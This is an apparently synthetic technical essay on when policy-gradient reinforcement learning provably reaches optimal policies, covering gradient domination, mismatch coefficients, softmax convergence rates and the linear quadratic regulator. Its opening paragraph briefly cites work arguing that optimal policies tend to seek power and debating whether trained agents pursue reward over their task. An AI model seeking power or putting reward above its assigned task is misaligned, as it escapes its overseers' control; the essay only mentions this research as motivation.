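# When policy-gradient methods provably reach optimal policies, and whether large networks meet the conditions

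## What does it mean for policy-gradient training to reach an optimal policy?

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. They adjust the agent's parameters (in a neural network, the weights) in the direction that raises expected reward. Many arguments about AI systems predict behavior from what would maximize reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), for instance, derives results about what optimal policies do under most reward functions, with the caveat, in an appendix, that humans and other bounded agents generally cannot compute optimal policies for arbitrary objectives. Such arguments describe a trained system only to the extent that training brought it close to maximum expected reward, which is not guaranteed. The essay *Reward is not the optimization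 target*, which focuses on policy-gradient training, disputes the further claim that training on reward yields an agent that reliably picks reward over completing its task.

### States, actions and values

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model sequential choice. At each step, the agent is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) assume finite sets of states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A bandit is an MDP with a single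 state, in which the agent chooses among actions called arms, each with its own mean reward.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-value, Q^π(s,a), is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

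One more quantity records where the agent spends its time. The discounted state visitation is

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

and the factor (1−γ) makes these numbers sum to one over all states. If the agent's run stopped with probability 1−γ after every step, d^π(s) would be the chance that it stopped in state s.

An optimal policy π⋆ attains the highest possible value, V⋆. Bellman and Dreyfus showed in 1959 that a single policy can do this from every starting state. At least one such policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

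Gradient methods need policies that vary smoothly with their parameters θ, and deterministic ones do not. The standard smooth choice for small problems is the tabular softmax policy, with one free parameter θ(s,a) for each state and action:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

This softmax class can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely. But exponentials are never zero, so every action keeps some probability, and the policy becomes deterministic only as parameters go to infinity. "Reaching" an optimal policy therefore means that the trained policy's value approaches V⋆. No finite parameters attain V⋆ except where actions tie.

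### What one gradient step does

The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in 1999 for any differentiable policy, expresses the slope of the value in terms of things an agent can observe while acting:

∇V = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A^π(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

The expectation is over states drawn from d^π and actions drawn from π. The formula contains no derivative of the state distribution, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The proof expresses the value of a state as the sum over actions of π(a|s)Q^π(s,a) and differentiates it using the product rule. This gives two terms. The first contains the change in the action probabilities at the current state, and the second is γ times the expected gradient of the value at the next state. Expanding that gradient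 in the same way at each later state gives a sum of the first kind of term over all states, weighted by discounted visits. The result is the formula with Q in place of A. Replacing Q with A leaves the gradient unchanged because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so subtracting any amount that does not depend on the action does not affect the expectation.

For the tabular softmax policy the theorem reduces to a product:

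∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d^π(s) · π(a|s) · A^π(s,a) / (1−γ)

The advantage sets the direction of the update, raising the parameters of better-than-average actions and lowering the others. The factor 1/(1−γ) converts an average per step into a total over the discounted run. The remaining two factors cause trouble because, as Jamieson points out in *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, d^π(s) gives a tiny effective learning rate to states the current policy rarely visits, and π(a|s) does the same to actions it rarely takes. Even an excellent action produces almost no gradient if the agent almost never tries it.

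Suppose, for example, that a bandit has two arms, and the better arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.3. The problem has one state and one decision, so d = 1 and γ = 0. If both parameters start at zero, each arm has probability 0.5 and the policy's value is 0.55. The advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, and multiplying them by the probabilities gives gradients of +0.125 and −0.125. A step of size 4 moves the parameters to +0.5 and −0.5, which raises the better arm's probability to 0.731 and the policy's value to 0.666.

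If the same bandit starts with probability 0.01 on the better arm, the value is 0.305 and that arm's advantage nearly doubles, to 0.495. But its gradient is only 0.01 × 0.495 ≈ 0.005, about a twenty-fifth of its earlier value. The same step of size 4 raises the arm's probability only from 0.0100 to 0.0104, so the agent learns far more slowly even though it has far more to gain.

### Exact and sampled gradients

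Both steps above used the exact gradient, which requires the true mean rewards and, in a larger MDP, the transition probabilities of every state. Many of the convergence theorems assume this knowledge. Cen and Chi (2023) assume it throughout their survey, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, to study the optimization problem separately from the statistical one. A real training run provides only the actions the agent took and the rewards that followed.

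Williams (1992) introduced REINFORCE, the basic sampled method, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It multiplies the reward that followed each action by the gradient of that action's log-probability and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. Its average update lies along the true gradient, but a single update can point the other way. For example, if the arms of the earlier even-odds bandit always pay 0.8 and 0.3, REINFORCE's gradient estimate for the better arm's parameter is 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4 when the agent draws that arm. When the agent draws the worse arm, the estimate is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, because any positive reward makes the action just taken more likely. The two estimates average to the correct +0.125, but half of the updates make the policy worse.

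Subtracting a baseline, a reference level that does not depend on the action, reduces this noise without changing the average. With the policy's value of 0.55 as the baseline, both draws in the example give exactly +0.125. The noise cancels completely here because the two actions are equally likely and their payoffs are fixed. Over long runs, the estimate depends on the total reward of a whole trajectory, and Jamieson describes its variance as typically huge.

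According to Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient requires sampling states from the discounted visitation distribution and using an unbiased estimate of Q. The common practice of cutting every run at a fixed length biases the estimate of Q when the objective has an infinite horizon. Zhang and colleagues instead draw the length of each run at random from a geometric distribution.

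Two descendants of REINFORCE matter for large networks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several passes of gradient steps over each batch of samples. PPO clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes for language models, keeps the clipping but replaces PPO's learned value function with a comparison among several answers sampled for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage under GRPO is its reward relative to the group's mean and standard deviation. In this setting, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

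Neither PPO nor GRPO is plain gradient ascent on the value. PPO's clipped objective matches the unclipped one to first order at the policy that collected the data, but the two diverge as updates on a single batch move the parameters away from that policy. Clipping helps in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. But a theorem about exact gradient ascent does not automatically cover PPO or GRPO.

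### Four senses of convergence

The word "converges" can stand for four different results about policy gradients, and a proof of one may leave the others open.

The weakest result is convergence to a stationary point, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero. It requires little more than a bounded value and a smooth objective, one whose gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move. A step of size 1/β then raises the value by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β. Since the value cannot exceed V⋆, the smallest squared gradient length after T steps is at most 2β(V⋆ − V₀)/T, where V₀ is the value at the start. Sampled gradients add an error term that grows with their variance and shrinks only as 1/√T.

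That argument does not show that the policy is good. If the better arm of the bandit has probability one in a million, the gradient is about 0.0000005, which would pass most convergence tests, yet the value is 0.3 out of a possible 0.8. A stationary point can also be a saddle point, where the value still rises in some directions. Papers have often blurred the distinction between stationary points and local optima. Sutton and colleagues announced convergence to a "locally optimal policy", but their theorem establishes only that the gradient goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier work for misusing the term, and they prove that a modified method with periodically enlarged steps escapes saddle points under conditions on the rewards and the policy class. Even a true local optimum may be much worse than the global one.

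Convergence to the best policy in a class is a stronger claim, but how much it guarantees depends on the class. Suppose an agent faces one of two situations with equal probability. Going left earns a reward of 1 in the first, going right earns 0.6 in the second, and the wrong choice earns nothing. If the policies in a class cannot distinguish the situations, each must go left with the same probability in both. The best of them always goes left and has an expected reward of 0.5, while the best possible policy has 0.8. Better optimization within the class cannot close this gap. Agarwal and colleagues call a class complete if it can represent every stochastic policy. For restricted classes, including log-linear policies (a softmax over scores that are linear in fixed features) and neural ones, they write that the most one may hope for is to do as well as the best policy in the class.

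When people say that training finds the optimum, they usually mean that it converges to the best policy of all. For a complete class such as tabular softmax, this is the same as converging to the best policy in the class. For any other class, a separate argument must show that the class contains a policy as good as π⋆, or nearly so. In either case the optimization has to succeed, and no general theorem can guarantee that it will do so efficiently. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the global optimum for an arbitrary smooth policy class can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

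A method can converge to V⋆ in the limit and still need an infeasible number of steps to get close. A more useful guarantee bounds the number of steps needed to bring the value within some ε of V⋆, in terms of ε, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1−γ). For example, exact gradient ascent on tabular softmax policies always converges to V⋆ given a suitable step size and a starting distribution that covers every state, but Cen and Chi report a family of MDPs on which it can take more than exponentially many steps to come within 0.15 of V⋆. Bounds also differ in which policy they describe. Many apply to the best policy found during training. With exact gradients and small steps, this is also the last policy, because the value never falls. With sampled gradients, the last policy may be worse than the best one.

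Before 2018, the general guarantee for policy-gradient methods was only that they reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Agarwal and colleagues call this the "folklore guarantee", and it left open whether the methods find an optimal policy even with exact gradients and unlimited time. An early exception was the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which a controller steers a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2019; first published in 2018) proved global convergence for this problem, both with exact gradients and for a version that learns from simulated runs. The proof relies on gradient domination, a property under which a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal value. Chi and colleagues credit that paper, along with the work of Agarwal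 and colleagues and of Bhandari and Russo in 2019, with opening the current line of theory, which exploits the structure of particular policy classes and problems to prove stronger results than the convergence to stationary points given by general-purpose optimization theory.

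## How can gradient ascent find the best policy when the objective is not concave?

Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current parameters. That is enough to maximize a concave function, whose graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, because every local maximum is also global. But expected reward is not concave in the policy, even when the policy is a lookup table. The global guarantees for small problems depend instead on gradient domination, which holds only if training reaches the right states.

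### Why the objective is not concave

Agarwal and colleagues use an example with two decisions in a row to show that the objective is not concave. In state 1, the agent continues to state 2 with probability p and otherwise stops with no reward. In state 2, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. Without discounting, the policy's value is pq, because the agent must reach state 2 to earn the reward. A policy with p = q = 3/4 earns 9/16, and one with p = q = 1/4 earns 1/16, for an average of 5/16. The policy halfway between them, p = q = 1/2, earns only 1/4, whereas a concave function would be at least 5/16 there.

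Non-concavity alone does not trap gradient ascent. As long as p and q are both above zero, raising either one raises the value, and the climb ends only at p = q = 1. But at p = q = 0, the worst policy, both slopes are zero. Raising p alone gains nothing because the agent would still choose badly in state 2, and raising q alone gains nothing because the agent never reaches state 2.

If half of the training runs instead start in state 2, the objective becomes ½pq + ½q. Its slope in q is ½(1 + p), which is at least ½. Gradient ascent raises q first, which makes continuing worthwhile, and then raises p. The new objective is still not concave, but its only stationary point is the best policy.

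### From advantages to gradient domination

The general argument starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. For any two policies π and π′ and any starting state s₀,

V^π(s₀) − V^π′(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A^π′(s,a) ]

where the expectation is over states drawn from d^π and actions drawn from π. In words, the gain from switching from π′ to π is the total of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path.

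To prove the lemma, we run π and add up γᵗ[r(sₜ,aₜ) + γV^π′(sₜ₊₁) − V^π′(sₜ)] over all steps t. Each value of V^π′ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to the discounted rewards minus V^π′(s₀). The average of this sum is the left side of the lemma. Given sₜ and aₜ, the average of the term in brackets is the advantage A^π′(sₜ,aₜ), so adding up the discounted advantages and averaging over runs gives the right side.

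In the two-decision example, the policy p = q = 1/2 has value 1/4 and the best policy has value 1. Under the first policy, continuing has an advantage of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and the rewarding action in state 2 has an advantage of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. These advantages sum to 3/4, the difference between the two policies' values.

The lemma holds exactly no matter how far apart the two policies are. So if a policy performs far worse than the optimal one, some action at a state the optimal policy visits must have a clearly positive advantage. The remaining question is whether the gradient reflects that advantage.

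Agarwal and colleagues first answer this question for the simplest case, in which the probabilities π(a|s) are themselves the parameters. We evaluate the policy from starting states drawn from a distribution ρ and train it from starting states drawn from a distribution μ. Let d⋆(s) be the optimal policy's discounted visitation starting from ρ, and d(s) the current policy's visitation starting from μ. The gradient of the training objective V^π(μ) with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q^π(s,a)/(1−γ).

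Applying the lemma to π⋆ and the current policy π gives

V⋆(ρ) − V^π(ρ) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d⋆(s) Σₐ π⋆(a|s) A^π(s,a)

The inner sum is an average of advantages, so it cannot exceed the largest advantage in that state. That largest advantage is never negative, because advantages average to zero under π. Writing d⋆(s) as [d⋆(s)/d(s)] · d(s) and pulling out the largest ratio then gives

V⋆(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ maxₛ [d⋆(s)/d(s)] · 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) maxₐ A^π(s,a)

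Everything after the ratio can be computed from the gradient. For a move from π to another policy π̄, the gradient predicts a rise equal to the sum of (π̄(a|s) − π(a|s)) · d(s)Q^π(s,a)/(1−γ) over states and actions. Replacing Q^π with A^π does not change this sum, because both policies' probabilities add up to one. The terms containing π then sum to zero, because the advantages average to zero under π. The predicted rise is largest when π̄ takes the action with the largest advantage in every state. This largest predicted rise, denoted G(π), equals 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) maxₐ A^π(s,a).

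The last step removes the current policy from the ratio. The first state of each run already contributes (1−γ)μ(s) to d(s), so d(s) is at least that large whatever the policy does. Therefore

V⋆(ρ) − V^π(ρ) ≤ D/(1−γ) · G(π),  with D = maxₛ d⋆(s)/μ(s)

This is gradient domination, with G(π) as the measure of the gradient's size. It gives a guarantee only if D is finite. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a version for undiscounted problems. The argument does not apply directly to softmax policies, because their gradient has an extra factor π(a|s) and can vanish while G(π) is still large.

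### The projected-gradient theorem

Projected gradient ascent adds η times the gradient to the table of probabilities and then moves each state's row to the nearest valid distribution. If a step turns the row (0.7, 0.3) into (1.2, 0.4), for instance, the projection returns (0.9, 0.1). With exact gradients and η = (1−γ)³/(2γ|A|), Agarwal and colleagues prove that at least one of the first T policies is within ε of optimal whenever

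T > 64γ|S||A|D² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the shortfall in value that we are willing to accept, measured from ρ. The proof combines gradient domination with the standard result that gradient ascent on a smooth function finds a nearly stationary point, and each factor has a traceable origin:

- The slope measure shrinks as 1/√T, so halving ε takes four times as many steps. D multiplies the slope measure, so it enters squared as well.
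- |S| appears because two policies can differ in every state, which puts them up to 2√|S| apart.
- Three of the six powers of 1/(1−γ) come from the smoothness constant, 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³. Two come from squaring the 1/(1−γ) in the gradient domination inequality, and one comes from the range of possible values.

The bound is polynomial, but it can be enormous. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and D = 10, values range from 0 to 10, and gradient ascent is guaranteed to come within 1 of the optimum after about 1.2 × 10¹¹ steps. This is a worst-case bound, and actual runs may need far fewer. The bound matters because it rules out bad stationary points and the need for exponentially many steps in any finite MDP, provided D is not too large.

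### What the mismatch coefficient assumes

D is the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. If training never starts in some state that policy visits, D is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that a uniform starting distribution keeps D at or below |S|. That is acceptable for a table of ten states, but 100 yes-or-no features give about 10³⁰ possible states, and the bound contains the square of D. The best μ would match the states that an optimal policy visits, and D could then be close to 1, but choosing it requires knowing in advance which states those are.

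Choosing μ freely also requires being able to start the agent in any state, which may be possible in a simulator but usually isn't in the physical world. If some runs start beside a reward that is far from the usual starting state, the agent doesn't have to discover how to get there. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable μ "circumvents the issues of strategic exploration". Their theorem is about optimization, and it avoids the exploration problem by assuming that D is finite.

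The step that replaced d(s) with (1−γ)μ(s) also relies on discounting, which ensures that the starting distribution μ keeps a weight of at least 1−γ in the visitation distribution d. When the goal is instead the long-run average reward per step, the visitation distribution no longer depends on the start. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that no choice of μ can then bound the mismatch, so a proof has to control it along the sequence of policies the algorithm produces.

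### Policy classes closed under improvement

Good coverage of states is not enough if the policy class links decisions across states. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which the agent minimizes cost. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. For discount factors above 1/2, the best policy always chooses right. Suppose the class contains only policies that choose right with the same probability θ in both states. This class includes the optimum, θ = 1.

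With γ = 0.9 and runs starting equally often in each state, the expected cost is 10.5 at θ = 0, rises to about 13.3 at θ = 0.32, then falls to 1 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from any θ below 0.32 ends at θ = 0, where the cost is more than ten times the minimum. Because training covers both states evenly, the failure comes from the policy class.

Bhandari and Russo trace the failure to policy improvement, the basic step of the classical policy iteration algorithm. This step picks the best action in each state, assuming the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. When θ is near 0, an agent in the left state does best to stay there, since it would soon return anyway. An agent in the right state also does best to stay. The improved policy therefore chooses left in the left state and right in the right state, which no single θ can express.

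Their main condition excludes this. A class is closed under policy improvement if, for every policy in the class, the improved policy is in the class as well. This is less demanding than containing every policy, and more demanding than containing an optimal one. Besides closure and differentiability, their theorem requires that

- the one-step problem of choosing the best improvement has no suboptimal stationary points within the class, and
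- the starting distribution covers every part of the state space that an optimal policy visits.

Under these conditions, every stationary point of the long-run objective is globally optimal. The proof uses the fact that, at the current policy, the gradient of the long-run cost equals the gradient of the one-step problem, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. A policy that is stationary for the long-run objective is therefore also stationary for the one-step problem, so no policy in the class offers a one-step improvement. By closure, no policy outside the class does either. Coverage extends this conclusion to the states that matter, and a policy that cannot be improved in one step at those states is optimal. If the one-step problem also satisfies gradient domination, the long-run objective does too, with a constant that depends on the starting distribution.

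A table of all stochastic policies easily meets the conditions, because it contains the result of any improvement step and the one-step problem is linear in the probabilities. Optimal stopping is a less obvious case. An agent receives a sequence of offers and must decide when to accept one, and the natural policies set a threshold for each situation. An improvement step accepts an offer exactly when it exceeds the value of waiting, so the result is also a threshold policy. Coverage is also easy to obtain. If training starts from the long-run distribution of offers that an agent would see if it never accepted any, the relevant mismatch constant is at most 1, and a simulator can sample that distribution without knowing the best thresholds.

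Closure is unnecessary in problems with a fixed number of periods if each period has its own parameters and training sometimes starts in each period. The policy class then only has to contain an optimal policy, provided that the problem of minimizing one period's cost plus the optimal future cost has no suboptimal stationary points. The proof works backwards, showing that a policy at a stationary point must act optimally in the last period, then in the one before it, and so on. Bhandari and Russo apply this result to a shop that orders stock up to a target level in every period.

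Closure can also be approximate. If the class can always come within ε of the best one-step improvement, the average cost per step at any stationary point exceeds the optimum by at most κε/(1−γ), where κ is no larger than D. Two separate questions remain for a restricted class such as a neural network: whether it satisfies this condition with a small ε, and whether its one-step problem is free of bad stationary points.

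### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator has the same structure, but with infinitely many states and actions. The state x is a vector, such as the positions and velocities of a machine's parts, and a control u moves it to Ax + Bu. Each step has cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes being far from the target and using large controls. The best control is always linear, u = −K⋆x, so we only need to search for the matrix K with the lowest total cost C(K).

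This cost is not convex. Fazel and colleagues give two controller matrices for a three-dimensional system, each of which brings any starting state to zero within three steps. Under the average of the two matrices, some states grow about 2.2-fold at every step, so the cost is infinite.

The cost nevertheless satisfies gradient domination, in a stronger form than the tabular one:

C(K) − C(K⋆) ≤ ‖Σ⋆‖ / (m² σ) · ‖∇C(K)‖²

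Here Σ⋆ is the expected sum of xxᵀ along the optimal controller's path, m is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over starting states, and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of R. Because the gradient appears squared, each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess cost, so the number of steps grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the projected-gradient theorem.

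The theorem has two conditions. First, the starting states must vary in every direction, so that m is above zero. This is much less coverage than the tabular theorem needs, because the cost is a quadratic function of the state, and behavior in a few independent directions determines it everywhere. Second, the initial controller must already keep the system stable, so that its cost is finite and there is a gradient to follow.

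Stability also complicates the proof. The cost goes to infinity at the edge of the stable region, so it is not smooth in the sense that standard theorems require, and gradient domination alone is not enough to prove convergence. Fazel and colleagues show that the cost is nearly smooth away from that edge, and they choose steps small enough to keep the controller stable. For the version that learns from simulation, they perturb K at random, measure the cost of each perturbed controller and estimate the gradient from the differences. A polynomial number of simulated runs is enough, with a failure probability of at most e⁻ᵈ for a d-dimensional state.

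A recent extension, *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026), proves global convergence when one controller has to work for a range of systems. The systems must be similar enough for gradient domination to hold, and the initial controller must stabilize all of them with an LQR cost within a factor of 8 of the optimum.

### A chain with almost no gradient

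The tabular theorem needs a finite D, and Agarwal and colleagues show what can happen without one, using a chain of H + 2 states. The agent always starts at the left end, s₀, which leads to s₁. In each of the states s₁ to s_H, one of four actions moves the agent one state to the right and the other three move it one state to the left. Once the agent reaches the right end, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. No other state gives any reward. The discount factor is H/(H+1), which is high enough to make reaching the right end worthwhile.

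Suppose that in every state the policy takes the rightward action with a positive probability below 1/4. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the policy's value is then at least (H+1)/8 − (H+1)²/3ᴴ below the optimum. They also prove that the kth derivative of the value has norm at most (1/3)^(H/4) for every k up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1. In short chains this limit on k is below 1, so the result does not cover even the gradient. At H = 600 the limit is about 1.1, so the result does cover the gradient. Its norm is at most (1/3)¹⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷², even though the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum.

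The gradient at each state depends on both how often the agent gets there and how much its choice there affects the eventual reward. An agent that moves right less than a quarter of the time keeps drifting back. Near the start of the chain, its choices barely affect its chance of reaching the far end. Its choices matter much more near the far end, but it almost never gets there, so the gradient is tiny in both places. Sampled runs would hardly ever contain a reward, but the result is about exact gradients. On an ordinary computer, adding 10⁻⁷² to a probability of 0.2 does not change the stored number.

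This is consistent with the projected-gradient theorem, because all training runs start at s₀, so D is infinite. If they started uniformly across the 602 states, D would be about 221. The gradient for moving right in the state next to the reward would exceed 0.8, and the policy could improve there first and then in the states further back. The theorem's bound on the number of steps needed to come within 75 of the optimum would still be about 6 × 10²², but it would grow polynomially with the length of the chain.

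Methods for escaping saddle points do not help with the original chain. They look for upward curvature where the slope is close to zero, or add a small random push and rely on the curvature to move the parameters further away. But in a chain longer than about H = 900, the curvature is negligible too, because the bound applies to the second derivative as well as the first. A small random push does little because the bound holds wherever all rightward probabilities are below 1/4. Bhandari and Russo add that, in a similar chain, starting every run from the same state can create true suboptimal local optima, where no small change to the policy improves it.

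Other algorithms, however, solve the chain easily. Agarwal and colleagues note that exploration methods such as E³ and R-MAX need only a polynomial number of samples. These methods track which actions the agent has tried in each state and plan routes to those it has not. R-MAX treats every insufficiently tried action as if it led to the highest possible reward. In the chain, an agent that remembers the result of each action needs at most seven moves to get from one state to the next: three wrong moves, three moves back and one correct move. For H = 600, it reaches the reward in at most about 4,200 moves.

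## Does softmax policy gradient always reach the optimum, and how long can it take?

The projected-gradient theorem does not cover softmax policies, which are more common in practice. Exact gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy still reaches the optimum in the limit, but it can take more than exponential time. This is because training can make the best action very rare before the rest of the policy is good enough for that action to lead to higher returns.

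### The convergence theorem

The first global guarantee for this method, from Agarwal and colleagues, has three conditions:

- the gradients are exact,
- the starting distribution μ gives every state a positive probability, and
- the step size η is at most (1−γ)³/8.

The value of every state then converges to V⋆ as the number of steps goes to infinity, whatever the initial parameters.

The limit on η is the reciprocal of the objective's smoothness constant, which is very small for long horizons (1.25 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.99). Liu, Li and Wei (2024) showed in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* that any constant step size works. A softmax step multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of η times its gradient, then renormalizes. Actions with positive advantages gain weight and actions with negative advantages lose it, so the old policy's advantages, averaged under the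 new policy, are at least zero in every state, however large the step. By the performance difference lemma, the value cannot fall.

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether training has to start in every state. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gave an example in which it does. Every action leads back to the state it was taken in, so the MDP is a collection of separate bandits. If training never starts in one of them, the gradient there is always zero and the policy there never improves. The example is limited because the neglected state doesn't affect the reward measured in training. Mei and colleagues left the question open for unichain MDPs, in which every policy eventually settles into a single connected group of states.

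### Why a small gradient is not enough

Gradient domination does not carry over to softmax policies, because their gradient contains an extra factor π(a|s). Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three arms that have rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. The gradient's norm is at most 3ε, while the policy's value is almost 1 below the optimum. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no fixed multiple of the gradient's norm bounds the shortfall.

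When the parameters are finite, a gradient of exactly zero means that the policy is optimal. Every action has a positive probability, and μ ensures that the agent visits every state, so the gradient is zero only if every advantage is zero, which means that no action improves on the policy in any state. The difficulty is that the gradient also tends to zero as the parameters diverge and the policy approaches any deterministic policy, including the worst one.

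Agarwal and colleagues prove by contradiction that softmax policy gradient cannot converge to suboptimal values. With small enough steps, the value of every state rises at every step, and it is bounded, so it converges. Suppose the limiting values are not optimal. Then in some state, at least one action has a higher limiting value than the state itself. Other actions may have lower limiting values than the state, and the rest are neutral, meaning their advantages tend to zero.

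The gradient tends to zero, but the advantages of the better and worse actions do not. The probabilities of those actions must therefore tend to zero, leaving all the probability on the neutral actions. Late in training, however, the better actions have positive advantages at every step, so their parameters only rise. Their probabilities can then tend to zero only if the parameter of some neutral action goes to infinity.

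Meanwhile, the worse actions' parameters fall without limit, and these actions become negligible even compared with the better ones. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so once the worse actions no longer matter, the neutral actions must have slightly negative advantages to offset the better ones. Gradient ascent then lowers the neutral actions' parameters on balance, which contradicts their growth to infinity. (The full proof takes extra care with neutral actions that themselves become rare.)

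This argument gives no bound on the number of steps. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence is exponentially slow in some relevant quantities, such as the number of states.

### The 1/t rate and its hidden constant

Mei and colleagues proved the first rate. In a bandit, let a⋆ be the best arm and let δ be the shortfall, the best arm's reward minus the policy's value. The best arm's component of the gradient is π(a⋆) times its advantage, and its advantage is δ. The whole gradient is at least as long as one of its components, so

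‖∇V‖ ≥ π(a⋆) · δ

Bounds that force the gradient to be large when the shortfall is large are called Łojasiewicz inequalities. This one is non-uniform because the multiplier π(a⋆) changes with the policy.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a step of size 2/5 raises the value by at least ‖∇V‖²/5. If the best arm's probability never falls below c, each step therefore reduces the shortfall by at least c²δ²/5. It follows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per step, and after t steps

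δ ≤ 5/(c²t)

The constant c is the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in training. Mei and colleagues use the earlier convergence theorem to show that c is positive. The best arm's probability tends to 1 and never reaches zero on the way, so it has a positive minimum. This argument does not give the size of c, but c is known for a bandit with K arms and a uniform initial policy. In that case, the best arm receives the largest update at every step, so its probability never falls below its initial value and c = 1/K.

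The result for MDPs has the same form. Here c is the lowest probability of the optimal action in any state at any step, and d⋆ is the optimal policy's visitation when it starts from μ. With η = (1−γ)³/8, the shortfall from any starting distribution ρ is at most

16|S| / (c²(1−γ)⁶t) · (maxₛ d⋆(s)/μ(s))² · maxₛ 1/μ(s)

Under this bound, halving the final error takes twice as many steps, compared with four times as many under the projected-gradient bound. But this bound also depends on c, which may be extremely small, and the projected-gradient bound has no such constant.

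No constant step size improves on the 1/t rate. For a bandit whose best arm pays Δ more than the next best, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t) for step sizes up to 1. The gradient's length is at most proportional to the shortfall, so each step gains at most an amount proportional to the shortfall squared, and progress slows as the policy improves. Liu and colleagues extend the 1/t lower bound to every constant step size. They also give an adaptive step size that makes the shortfall shrink geometrically.

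### A bandit whose best arm becomes rarer

In a bandit with only three arms, c can be much smaller than the best arm's initial probability. Suppose the policy starts almost certain to choose the second-best arm. Its value is 0.8992, and the exact gradients are as follows.

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | +0.1008 | +0.0001 |
| Second best | 0.9 | 0.998 | +0.0008 | +0.0008 |
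| Worst | 0 | 0.001 | −0.8992 | −0.0009 |

The second-best arm has a tiny advantage, only because the worst arm lowers the average reward below 0.9. But the policy chooses the second-best arm almost every time, so its parameter rises about eight times as fast as the best arm's. Softmax probabilities depend on differences between parameters, so the best arm's probability falls even though its parameter and the expected reward both rise.

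Mei and colleagues derive the point at which this reverses. Near the second-best arm's corner, meaning the region where the policy almost always chooses that arm, the best arm gains on it only when

π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

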